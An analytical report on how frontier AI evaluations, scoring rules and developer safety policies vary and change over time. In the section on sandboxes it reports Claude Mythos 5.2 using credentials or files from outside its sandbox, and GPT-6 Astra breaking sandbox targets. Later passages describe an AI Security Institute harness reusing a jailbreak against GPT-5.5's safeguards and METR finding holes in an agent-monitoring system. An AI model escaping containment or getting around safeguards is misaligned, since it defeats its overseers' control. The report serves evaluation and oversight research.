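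On 3 March, METR recorded a correction to its time horizon estimates in the update log of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Later that month, its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explained the mistake and compared every model's estimates before and after. The correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. If a developer's policy had required stronger safeguards at ten hours, a 20% cut would have taken a model from 12 hours to 9.6, below the threshold. But METR made the correction because its program had not followed its published method, a reason that would have applied equally if the correction had raised the estimates.

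Outsiders could check the work because METR publishes its data and analysis code. One had already re-analysed the data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. A statistician who does some work with METR replied to the re-analysis and agreed with its approach to the 80% time horizon. But this exchange was about the method in general and did not review the correction.

Other choices affect the estimate more than the mistake did. METR found that leaving out tasks whose details are public would cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Using other reasonable curves could change it by a factor of about 1.5. Allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths might lower it by 25–40%, though METR was very unsure of this figure. An organisation could pick whichever option gave the answer it wanted and still be able to defend the choice. METR's best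 protection against being suspected of this was to publish the alternatives side by side.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original study's main authors, had already warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also acknowledged that models had nearly outgrown the enlarged set of tasks. In May, METR added a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The notice changed none of the published numbers but narrowed what people could claim from them.

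### ARC Prize's new human baseline

The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that makes tests of general reasoning. Its benchmark *ARC-AGI-3 (2026)* shows how a small rule change can rearrange results, although it is not a safety evaluation. The test taker plays 135 simple games without instructions and must work out the rules and goal of each. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI system needs $a$, the system scores $(h/a)^2$ for that level, up to a maximum.

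At its launch in March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 took its human baseline, $h$, from the second-best of about ten people who tried each game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best scores as 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT 5.4 and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. On 14 April, ARC Prize replaced the second-best person with the median and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The revised paper gave the best launch score as 0.50%, for Opus 4.6.

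Squaring magnifies a change in the baseline. Suppose the second-best person finishes a level in 20 actions, the median person in 25, and the model in 200. Moving the baseline from the second-best person to the median raises it by a quarter, but raises the model's score by more than half, from 1% to 1.56%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect marginal, about half a percentage point for both people and AI. Half a point is marginal for a person who scores 90%, but Opus 4.6 gained only a quarter of a point and its score doubled, overtaking Gemini's.

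ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change, based on nearly a million scorecards that players had submitted on its public games. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the baseline out of reach however well someone played afterwards. A player who easily beat the baseline on almost every level could also finish below 100% because of one poor level. Neither reason depends on how any AI model scored. The change also slightly weakened the foundation's headline contrast between people and machines, so it is hard to see a self-interested motive for it.

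The foundation published 342 recordings of people playing the 25 public games, which lets outsiders examine its claims about human performance. "100% solvable by humans" means that at least two people finished each game. Players finished the whole game in 145 of the 342 recordings (42%), and in one game only 2 of 14 players succeeded.

In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum critic calls the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to produce a striking result. Moving to the median doesn't answer this objection, because the median includes only people who completed the level. The critic also complains that the score cannot show superhuman performance. Raising the maximum for each level helps only a little, because no system can score more than 100% overall.

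ARC Prize changed what it reports again in September, and this time its reasons were harder to separate from a result. At launch, it had said its official leaderboard would not use a harness, because a general intelligence should not need outside help designed for the task. It had evidence that such help did not carry over to new games. With a harness hand-built at Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

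ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that lets any model carry forward its own notes. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for preserving hidden reasoning and compressing long conversations. ARC Prize said it would report both kinds of score from then on.

Those features are not specific to the games, so the second score is compatible with the main argument at launch. But ARC Prize announced the new policy in the same post as the 99.9% score, and the post gives both scores only for Astra. To compare models under the new condition, readers would need older models to be rescored with their own providers' features. ARC Prize does label the two conditions clearly and publish its testing code, and it still recommends the standard harness for comparisons between companies.

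### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Revising a policy can change what a company has to do about a measured result. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, explains in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time.

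Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and regular risk reports with rules for external review. Anthropic largely replaced a threshold that required action with a reporting standard.

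Anthropic (2026) announced the change in a public post that explained some of the thinking behind it. The company's list of policy versions includes redlines (copies with the changes marked) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, the version that changed most. A redline of an almost complete rewrite might have been unreadable. A list of the old commitments showing which ones were kept would have been more useful.

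Anthropic said it had learned from more than two years of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. It argued that governments had acted slowly and that a company could not easily meet some of the strictest requirements alone. A personal post by someone at the company, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3 (2026)*, adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The post concedes that it had been easy to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast".

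These reasons do not rest on one model's test results, but they have a weakness. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at the greatest disadvantage, which is when competitors carry on. If competition is a good enough reason to drop the pledge, the pledge offered little protection in the situation it was written for. Anthropic already had competitors when it first made the pledge in 2023, so the case for dropping it depends on what has changed since. Slow progress by governments is a real change, but Anthropic could have foreseen it.

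The best defence of the revision is that a pause by one careful company might hand the lead to less careful ones. Also, if Anthropic no longer believed it would keep the pledge, saying so was better than letting regulators and the public rely on it. This second argument supports announcing the change more than it supports the new rule, because Anthropic could have been equally honest while keeping a narrower promise, such as pausing deployment but not research.

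Models can also be rescored under a revised policy. Anthropic could apply versions 2.2 and 3.0 of its policy to the same models and publish any case in which the old version would have required a pause and the new one would not. This would show whether the change had any immediate effect.

GovAI, an outside organisation, analysed the new policy after its release. Version 3.0 provides for external review of Anthropic's risk reports, but not of changes to the policy itself. Such changes still affect people outside the company. GovAI notes that policies of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

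### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the behaviour of rivals

OpenAI has stated in advance when it might loosen its own rules. When it published its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

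When a company changes a rule, a condition it wrote in advance is better than an excuse it finds afterwards, because outsiders can ask whether the condition was met. OpenAI promises to announce such a change and to give a reason based on outside events, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to confirm that the risks have changed.

The clause also gives the least careful developer influence over everyone else's rules. Suppose three developers' safeguards score 10, 8 and 6 for strictness. If the third releases a dangerous model, the other two can both drop to 7 and still claim to be more protective. If the third then drops to 4, they can drop to 5. Each company has kept its promise, but the strictest developer's score has fallen from 10 to 5. The requirement to assess overall risk should stop this, but each developer would assess only its own small step.

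Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar escape clause. The February 2025 version said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The next version, in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments, where a model can do damage without being released to the public. These additions could only make a release harder, so Google DeepMind's reasons for them did not depend on wanting to release a particular model.

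OpenAI next rewrote its policy after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. An incident like this is a good reason to revise a policy because it is evidence about whether the rules work, as well as about how one model scored.

The timing still calls for care because OpenAI had already said that Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at that level until the company had specified suitable safeguards. Any change to the requirements for Critical models would therefore affect a model OpenAI already had. OpenAI could answer suspicions most clearly by publishing what the 2025 text required for Astra next to what the new text requires, and having outside reviewers confirm the comparison.

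### Normalisation of deviance

A series of revisions can loosen a policy even if each one looks reasonable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this kind of process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster. Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets.

The booster's design assumed that hot gas would not damage these seals. When engineers found damage after earlier flights, they analysed it, concluded that the remaining safety margin was large enough, and classified the problem as an acceptable risk. Each safe return made further damage seem more normal. On the night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that cold weather could make the seals less reliable, but the company's managers overruled them.

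Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the people involved mostly followed their procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. They recorded their decisions in formal reviews, so announcing each change inside the organisation did not protect the crew.

Applied to AI developers, the hypothesis is that they relax their safety rules step by step, each time treating the absence of a disaster as evidence that the relaxed rule is safe. Suppose a hypothetical developer raises its threshold for dangerous transcripts by a quarter three times, from 20% to 25%, then to about 31% and 39%. Each increase looks modest compared with the previous version, but together they nearly double the original threshold.

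Some revisions appear to have loosened the rules. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic narrowed the kinds of insider threat that one of its security standards covered. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks and said it would handle persuasion through other policies. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is the largest example.

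These cases show the direction of change but not Vaughan's mechanism. Anthropic defended version 3.0 by pointing to competitors and governments, not by arguing that earlier releases had turned out fine. The revision looks more like a deliberate choice under pressure than a gradual loss of alarm. Better evidence for normalisation would be an exception that staff granted repeatedly and later wrote into the rules, or test reports that routinely noted an oddity that had once stopped an evaluation. Most of this evidence would be in internal records that outsiders rarely see.

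Developers have also tightened their rules or applied them when it was inconvenient. Google DeepMind added a threshold and widened its reviews. Anthropic gave Opus 4 stricter protections as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them. OpenAI declared in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level, although it could have argued that the definition was too strict.

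Applying every version of a policy to the same set of model results, and recording which versions would have required a delay or stronger safeguards, would be a better test of whether the policy has loosened than counting the changes in each direction. A company can add a rule that constrains nothing while relaxing the one that would have delayed its next release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026 in its changelog, which is enough to try this test. Redlines are little help because each one shows only the changes from the previous version, and a slow loosening would be visible only in a comparison with the first.

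## How standards differ between organisations

Developers often run a model in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested whether their models can get out of one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that GPT-6 Astra broke through 10 of the 22 targets (45.5%) in OpenAI's test, Sandbox Bench.

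The two tests measured different things, so their results do not mean that Astra is 15 times as likely to escape. Anthropic deliberately weakened its sandbox and set tasks that, in most cases, a model could solve only by escaping, so its test measured how often the model chose to escape. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of programs resembling those in its own systems and asked it to break them, so its test measured skill, which a model could have without choosing to escape.

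Organisations may reach different results because they test for different risks, or because they compare the same score with different thresholds. Their set-ups may also differ, including the harness, the tools, the number of attempts and how much reasoning the model does in each attempt. Organisations may also report different details, which affects whether readers notice these differences.

### One model, two harnesses

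Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the one that uses OpenAI's memory features, show how much the set-up can matter. ARC Prize published both on the same day, and it also varied how much reasoning Astra could do:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
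| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is almost the same when both are measured at max effort. Effort made a large difference with the standard harness but almost none with the other. Astra mostly needed a better memory to play these games, but an evaluator who had tried only the standard harness might have concluded that it needed a lot of reasoning.

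OpenAI had described the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, so staff looked at some of its attempts. The official harness was discarding the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

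OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself and found an even larger effect in percentage points. The two organisations mainly disagree about what the test is for. ARC Prize uses a minimal harness so that it can compare companies' models under the same conditions, while OpenAI wants conditions that match how people use its products. OpenAI's approach is more suitable for a safety evaluation meant to measure how much a model can do, because someone misusing the model could turn on the same features.

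Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on a different harness with Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. The difference between those scores is 92 percentage points, but Astra beat Sol by 55 points when both used the standard harness. The other 37 points came from changing the harness.

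### One attempt or five

Suppose two invented developers test the same model on the same cyberattack. The model succeeds in 30% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. Both developers require stronger safeguards if the model's score is above 50%. The first reports the success rate per attempt, which is 30%, and releases the model as it is. The second gives the model five attempts and counts the attack as a success if any of them works. If $p$ is the chance of success per attempt and $k$ is the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is

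$$1-(1-p)^k = 1-0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

The second developer therefore reports 83% and adds the safeguards. Neither developer has made an error or hidden anything, and their policies contain the same number. But the second developer's rule is far stricter in practice, because a model that succeeds in only about 13% of attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

Which rule is better depends on the attack. An attacker who can retry without penalty needs to succeed only once, so the second rule fits. But failed attempts can alert defenders. If each failure had a 50% chance of ending the attack, the model would succeed within five attempts about 46% of the time, just below the threshold.

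Readers cannot convert between single-attempt and five-attempt scores unless they know how success varies between tasks. Suppose a model averages 30% on single attempts at 100 tasks because it always solves 30 of them and never solves the other 70. With five attempts at each task, it would still score 30%. Other models with the same single-attempt average could score anywhere from 30% to 83% with five attempts.

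Developers use several such rules, even within one system card. On ExploitBench, where a model has to write exploits for known software flaws, OpenAI gave Astra full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ran the attacker's code. ExploitBench also gives partial credit for intermediate steps, whereas another benchmark, ExploitGym, gives none. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, OpenAI reported results for one attempt and for the best of four. Publishing both is most useful because readers can choose the figure that suits the threat they have in mind.

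### Biological risk at three developers

Anthropic and OpenAI divide biological risk into two similar levels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the lower level, CB-1, as meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches the higher level, CB-2, if it can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. OpenAI's High level likewise concerns novices and known threats, and its Critical level covers helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. However, a model can also reach Critical by completing the whole engineering process without human help, which goes beyond replacing an expert.

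In September 2026, the two companies used different approaches and both concluded that their newest models had reached the lower level but not the higher one.

For the lower level, OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory work and compared Astra's scores with those of human experts. Astra refused some questions, and OpenAI counted the refusals as successes to get a cautious upper limit on what the model knows. The table shows how the scores change under three rules. OpenAI published the figures in the second and fourth columns, and the third column is calculated from them.

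| Test (and OpenAI's threshold) | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (31%) | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols (54%) | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (80%) | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols (36.4%) | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

The rule that refusals count as successes decides whether Astra crosses the threshold on the test of tacit knowledge, which has 60 questions about things people learn mainly by doing the work. Astra's percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. The rule is a sensible precaution, but it also makes a model look more dangerous if its developer trains it to refuse more often. OpenAI says this explains most of the large increases in Astra's scores over earlier models. Testing a version trained not to refuse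 would give a clearer result, and OpenAI did use one for its tests of the Critical level.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, wrote the virology questions and also ran them on a pre-release version of Astra. It left out refusals and got 57.8%. OpenAI's results imply 60.2% under the same rule. With 322 questions, a difference of that size could easily be chance, so the two results broadly agree. The gap between SecureBio's 57.8% and OpenAI's published 63.1% is larger, but about half of it comes from the difference in scoring.

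The virology test is about the closest thing the field has to a common measure of biological knowledge. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks results on such tests, uses it because major developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum. But scores on the same questions are not necessarily comparable. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, gives that model's score as 57.4%. Astra scores lower than Mythos Preview if refusals count as failures, and higher under either of the other rules for scoring refusals. A reader would need to know how Anthropic treated refusals to rank the two models.

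The companies differ more over the higher level. OpenAI gave Astra four tests that asked it to predict unpublished laboratory data, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. It came closest on a test about engineered viruses used as delivery vehicles, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI based the thresholds for the other three partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and says setting them was difficult.

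Anthropic relies more on people. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's approach, lists three methods: experts probe the model, biologists attempt tasks with or without its help, and software runs automated tests. The second method, called an uplift trial, measures how much the model improves people's work. In one virology trial of Mythos Preview, average scores ranged from 0.27 for participants without a model to 0.68 for those with the most capable set-up. In a trial about a catastrophic scenario, graders found no plan that was both credible and highly dependent on the model's help. Anthropic also noted that Mythos Preview tended to overcomplicate its plans and could not reliably distinguish workable from unworkable approaches.

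Anthropic based its judgement on the model's weaknesses instead of a pass mark. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying for CB-2. This reasoning makes sense, but an outsider cannot check it as easily as OpenAI's comparison of 0.528 with 0.600. However, OpenAI's threshold is partly a guess, and predicting protein function is only a stand-in for designing a pathogen.

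Uplift trials come closer to measuring the harm itself, but they are hard to run on a large scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. If individual scores typically varied by 20 percentage points, the difference between two groups of nine would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the model could help a lot without the trial detecting it. MCNAIR's review of the Mythos 5.1 decision also highlights Anthropic's dependence on evaluations that require so much human work.

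In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. That difference has since narrowed, because OpenAI now cites earlier uplift studies in real laboratories and says that more such studies could change its conclusion about Astra.

The comparison with Google is less even because Google's documents concern older models and companies change their policies often. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) puts biological risks in the same category as chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Google also uses an extra kind of threshold, called an "alert threshold". In cybersecurity, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical capability level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Someone who read only that Gemini had "reached a threshold" might wrongly assume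 it had reached the equivalent of OpenAI's High level.

The companies also differ in what they reveal about outside testers. OpenAI names SecureBio as a tester for biology and the company Irregular for cybersecurity. Anthropic named the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design as testers of the model behind Mythos 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, criticised Google for not naming the outside testers of Gemini 3. He argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts when the model came out, even if their full reports took longer.

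### What evaluation reports leave out

Missing test settings are more common than missing names and harder to spot. *Evaluation Cards* reviewed public evaluation results using a purpose-built system that gathers them from leaderboards, testing software and contributors, matches up different names for the same model or benchmark, and flags missing information. By June 2026, the system held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

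The researchers grouped the results into 50,461 entries, each for one model on one metric of one benchmark. They checked whether each entry included the basic settings needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these were the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For agent benchmarks, they also looked for a description of the evaluation plan and its limits. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of entries, and every entry for an agent benchmark lacked both the plan and the limits.

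Developers disclosed fewer settings than outside organisations did. In 180 cases where a developer and an outside organisation had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outside organisations filled in 16.6% of these fields on average, and the developers filled in none. The system collects much of its data automatically, so it may have missed settings that developers published elsewhere, such as in a footnote, though a reader could easily miss those too.

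Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, so readers usually have nothing to compare a score with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). Those groups are a tiny part of the collection, though, and only 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one source had a disagreement.

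The 5% threshold also doesn't allow for chance. If two organisations each tested the same model on their own random sample of 100 questions, and the model's true score was 50%, their results would differ by more than five percentage points about 44% of the time. But chance cannot explain the largest gaps. GPT-5's reported scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. One organisation reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, while another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

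The collection seems to consist mostly of general benchmarks like these, not safety evaluations. Results that came only from the developer were rare on its safety benchmarks (0.8%, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks). This is only limited reassurance, because outsiders can run a public safety benchmark but cannot repeat OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge without the unpublished questions.

In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models, including many safety evaluations, that developers and outside testers published between 2023 and early 2025. For each of nine items, a report got 0 if it omitted the item, 1 if it gave minimal information and 2 if it was thorough. The average score was 0.86.

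Reports did best on acknowledging limitations (1.30), followed by what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how (1.15). They did much worse on the evaluators' access to the model and other resources (0.35), and worst on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Only seven of the 20 reports specified the resources available. None stated what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model. Scores also varied within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44.

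These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests. A report could get full marks for the item on review by stating that there had been no review and explaining why. The scale is also coarse, and the newest report scored dates from February 2025. Some later reports disclose more. In the Astra system card, for example, the UK AI Security Institute states that it had limited time to test how well people could monitor the model's reasoning, and that it could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent.

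Developers had little written guidance. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, government guidance and company policies. Eight called for information about the integrity of the evaluation process, and only two called for information about the evaluators' access and resources. None of the six company policies covered access.

### The same method or several

One response to this variation would be to require everyone to use the same method. People could then compare models directly, as they can with ARC Prize's standard harness. Developers would also find it harder to pick a method that gives them a favourable result. Without a common method, if five reasonable set-ups gave scores of 35%, 42%, 48%, 55% and 63%, a developer with a threshold of 50% could publish any of the first three scores and still describe its method accurately.

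But a common method can contain an error that everyone repeats. When OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it used the public grading program for SEC-Bench Pro, a test of how well models find software flaws. It later found that the program could not accurately identify which flaw an attack had exploited. For Astra, OpenAI had a second AI agent examine each attempt and check whether repairing the intended flaw would stop the attack. It reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. If every developer had used only the public program, their results might have been wrong even if they agreed closely.

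Using different tests can reduce the chance that every organisation misses the same dangerous ability. As a rough illustration, suppose each test has a 10% chance of missing it. If three organisations use the same test, the chance that all three miss the ability is still 10%. If they use three independent tests, the chance falls to 0.1%. In reality the benefit would be smaller, because evaluators share benchmarks, software and ideas about what an attack looks like. Using more tests also causes more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of raising one, the chance of at least one among three independent tests is 14%.

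Variety in methods is useful only if evaluators publish enough detail to explain why their results disagree. Without the settings behind GPT-5's differing mathematics scores, nobody can tell whether the gap came from the prompts, the scoring or a mistake. The case for uniformity is therefore strongest for reporting. Organisations could use different harnesses and still report the number of attempts, how they treated refusals and the reasoning effort in the same way.

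Running a small common set of tests alongside each organisation's own best effort seems better than relying on either alone. ARC Prize now does something like this by reporting results from both harnesses. At maximum effort, the two Astra runs cost about $26,000 and $17,000, which is trivial for OpenAI but could be a serious expense for a small evaluator. Running an uplift trial twice would be much harder, because someone has to recruit new participants and graders each time.

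When two methods disagree, the higher score is usually safer to act on, though not always more accurate, because evaluators often fail to draw out a model's full ability. In one ExploitBench task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that to run its code. ExploitBench gives full credit for running code, but ExploitGym would have given none because it requires a judge to confirm that the model used the intended flaw. A real attacker could use any flaw that works, but a well-maintained system has probably already fixed one that the model remembers from its training.

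## How standards pass from one organisation to another

An evaluator who wants results comparable with another organisation's can try to adopt its methods, but this can fail even when that organisation has described them accurately. Harry Collins, the sociologist of tacit knowledge, first studied this problem among physicists, tracing in *The TEA Set* (1974) how laboratories learned to build a new type of gas laser.

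### Learning to build a laser

A Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser in early 1970, about two years after it had secretly got one working. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

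Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished reports, though several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins mapped 12 such links, and four of them involved someone moving between laboratories for a long period, such as a student on a placement.

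The articles left things out partly on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. The builders also didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins says that builders who had only the circuit diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. Those who had visited another laboratory made a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode.

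Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes, and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this found it impossible. Another British laboratory got its laser to work with electrodes it had filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

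Scientists twice tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Rivalry also limited what laboratories shared. Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so their visitors learned only what they already knew to ask about. Even after Collins told the university laboratories who else was working on the problem, they did not contact each other. The British laboratory that helped the others most was a government laboratory so far ahead that it had little to lose.

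Collins acknowledges choosing a case that suited his argument. The technique was new, so few physicists had learned the relevant skills as students. Better documents might also have helped. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, but an American group that set out to follow it began by phoning its authors to check the measurements.

The laser builders knew they had copied a laser badly when it didn't work. AI evaluators may not notice a bad copy, because a badly copied evaluation still produces a score. For example, ARC Prize's harness gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score while discarding the model's reasoning.

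Evaluators also benefit from being able to copy software exactly. A document can explain what a test is for and what result should cause concern, but it can leave out a setting that nobody thought important. A program includes every setting, but it is much less useful for explaining why someone chose a setting or whether to change it for a new model. People who have run the test can often answer those questions, but they need time to teach others and may have promised to keep what they know confidential.

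### Inspect and other shared software

The best-documented example of a standard spreading through software is Inspect, an open-source tool for running evaluations that JJ Allaire developed during a sabbatical with the UK's AI Security Institute. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025) annotates a talk in which Allaire said that the institute used Inspect for nearly all its automated evaluations, and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI (listed as Grok) had adopted it.

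Allaire had an interest in describing his software as popular, and the talk included no figures on how much each company used it. A company could count as a user if one team ran a few benchmarks with it. METR's move to Inspect is better evidence, because METR announced the change and rescored models with the new harness.

An Inspect test has three main parts. The dataset contains the tasks and the correct answers or grading guidance. The solver determines how the model works on each task, for example by answering once or by using tools until it has finished. The scorer compares the result with the answer. Evaluators can borrow one part and write the others themselves. For example, the AI Security Institute has a package of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's refusals. Its testers can add one to a security test without rewriting the rest. Inspect also includes ready-made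 versions of other organisations' tests, such as Google DeepMind's capture-the-flag challenges.

Inspect automatically records the model, the solver, every input, output and score, the tokens used and any errors. An organisation that adopts it gets good records without designing a system for keeping them. Publishing the logs would fill many of the gaps in evaluation reports, but using Inspect does not require an organisation to publish them.

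Two organisations that use Inspect can still choose different token budgets, numbers of attempts and model judges, though tests submitted to its public collection have to meet written quality rules. Organisations also need to know when a setting is safe. One option runs the model's commands on the same file system as the evaluation itself, and Allaire warned that evaluators should use it only if the whole evaluation is already inside another sandbox. Inspect will run even without that outer sandbox, so someone who copied the settings but missed the warning could put their own system at risk.

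Developers also use software to pass on what they know about their models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks outside capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test of the company's models through Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges with a harness that preserved the important information from earlier in a long task. An evaluator who did not know this could easily underestimate the model.

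Asking everyone to use Codex gives OpenAI, the company being tested, some influence over how outsiders test it. But OpenAI describes Codex as a "common floor", so evaluators can try something stronger too. The AI Security Institute used Codex to build its own harness for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards. The harness reused one successful jailbreak throughout long conversations and worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied.

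### Evaluators who work with several developers

An evaluator who has tested one company's systems will probably be better at testing another's. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In November, METR agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's staff have to protect confidential information, so they cannot simply tell OpenAI what was wrong at Anthropic, but they can use their experience to decide where to look.

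Tacit norms could plausibly spread this way, but there is little public evidence that any particular practice has. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's past work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots.

Using the same evaluators had not given organisations a common method by August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) reports that few organisations could carry out third-party assessments, and that they often designed and analysed their tests differently, which made the results hard to compare. Repeating another team's test was also difficult because assessors could need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rubric, and often could not get all of these.

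### Joint exercises and changes of job

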